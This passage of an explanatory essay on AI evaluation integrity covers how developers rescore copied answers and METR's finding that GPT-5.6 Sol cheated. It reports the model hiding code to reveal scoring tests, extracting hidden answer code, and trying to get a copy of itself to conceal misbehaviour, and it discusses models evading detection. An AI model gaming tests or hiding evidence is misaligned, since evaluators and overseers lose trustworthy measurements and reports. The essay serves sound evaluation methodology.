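Marking copied answers wrong makes more sense if the score is meant to show how often the model solves a task within the rules. An attempt that broke a rule then counts as a failure, even if the model could have solved the task without breaking it. Marking these answers wrong also removes any gain from cheating that reviewers catch. But a model that opens a leaked page by accident loses the point too, even if it had already worked out the answer.

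Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published with Claude Opus 4.6, describes how the company searched the model's transcripts from Humanity's Last Exam for leaks and marked confirmed cases wrong, as it did for Claude Mythos Preview. An improved detector later found three more cases, which lowered Opus 4.6's score from 53.1% to 53.0%.

Anthropic also revised two scores on BrowseComp. For a single agent, the improved detector found three more unintended solutions. Anthropic marked them wrong without rerunning the questions, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. For a group of agents, the detector found 11. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those questions, and 8 of the 11 answers were still correct, so the score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. Marking all 11 wrong would have lowered it to about 85.9%.

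These corrections are too small to change anyone's judgment of the model. But the BrowseComp scores for the single agent and the group were treated differently, so they are slightly less comparable than they look.

### Three time horizons for one model

Rescoring made a far larger difference when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model is expected to complete half the time. METR detected a higher rate of cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same kind of harness. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would decide its score. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

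| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest estimate here is at least 23 times the lowest, whereas in the exam with 100 questions the highest score was less than a fifth above the lowest. A time horizon depends heavily on how a model does on the longest tasks, and discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of the informative ones. Counting those attempts as successes put the estimate well beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable.

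METR concluded that none of the three figures was a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. Based on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, it judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly more capable than the best existing models on software and research tasks. That judgement is useful, but some of the benchmark scores came from OpenAI, and a trend can't show whether a particular model departs from it.

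The standard method is stricter than the others, but its estimate of 11.3 hours is still uncertain. The model may have been able to complete some of the tasks on which it cheated without cheating, in which case the estimate is too low. METR also believes that prompts and task wording can affect how often models cheat, so clearer instructions might have led to a different estimate for the same model.

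### What transcripts leave out

Reviewers can check only the steps that were recorded. For Google's Gemini Deep Research, Wang and colleagues had the final answers, summaries and addresses of the pages visited, but not the full record of the search. They had to compare the questions with the contents of those pages, then check by hand whether the answers were there. This can show that a page contained an answer, but not whether the agent had already reached that answer before opening the page. Even a complete transcript wouldn't reveal that a model had memorised the answer in training, because there would be no search to record.

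Gaps in the record can also distort comparisons. Suppose two models each get 48 questions right by themselves and copy 12 more correct answers. Reviewers have the first model's full transcript, so they catch 10 of its copies and mark them wrong, leaving it with 50 points. They have only part of the second model's transcript and catch 6, leaving it with 54. The second model leads by four points only because reviewers could see less of what it did.

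Reviewers can't fill these gaps by asking the model. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) concludes that models' own reports and written reasoning are not reliable evidence of whether they cheated. Reviewers can still use an admission to find the right part of a transcript, but a denial is no reason to stop looking. The harness's record of commands and tool results is better evidence because it doesn't depend on the model's description.

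A low rate of detected cheating is therefore hard to interpret. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. But if a later model showed much less misbehaviour, METR would worry that it had learned to avoid detection. In some incidents that OpenAI had shared with METR, the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR says that nobody can use ordinary pre-release tests to rule out that a model has learned to avoid detection, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

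### What to publish about a review

CAISI wrote in 2026 that consistent practices for making evaluations transparent and reproducible were only beginning to emerge. It advises publishing transcripts where possible. The SWE-bench project does this for entries on its leaderboard. When users discovered that agents could find later fixes in a project's history, outsiders could therefore check how much this had affected the results. An evaluator who needs to keep the questions secret can publish transcripts for a representative subset, or at least describe the test conditions and the method of review.

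The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises checking automated graders against human judgements on a representative sample. If evaluators revise the procedure as they go, they should record what they changed, why, and how it affected the results. The same advice suits a cheating detector, because a reader told only that "a model reviewed the transcripts" can't tell whether it would have caught half the copied answers or nearly all of them.

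For the 100-question exam, a useful disclosure would give the number of transcripts reviewed, the reviewing models and rubric, and how many flags people confirmed. It would also report how many unflagged transcripts people read and what they found. Precision and recall should come with the underlying counts, because a figure of 83.3% is much less reliable when it is based on six leaks than on 600. The evaluator should also state how it treated the 10 copied answers and give the scores under the other treatments, so that readers who disagree with its choice can use a different score.

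Later corrections belong in the published record too. In its changelog, Anthropic gives the old and new scores and the number of extra cases. It also discloses that it rechecked only the best-scoring single-agent setup on BrowseComp.

Readers also need to know who could influence the published account. METR discloses that it worked under a confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. It therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.
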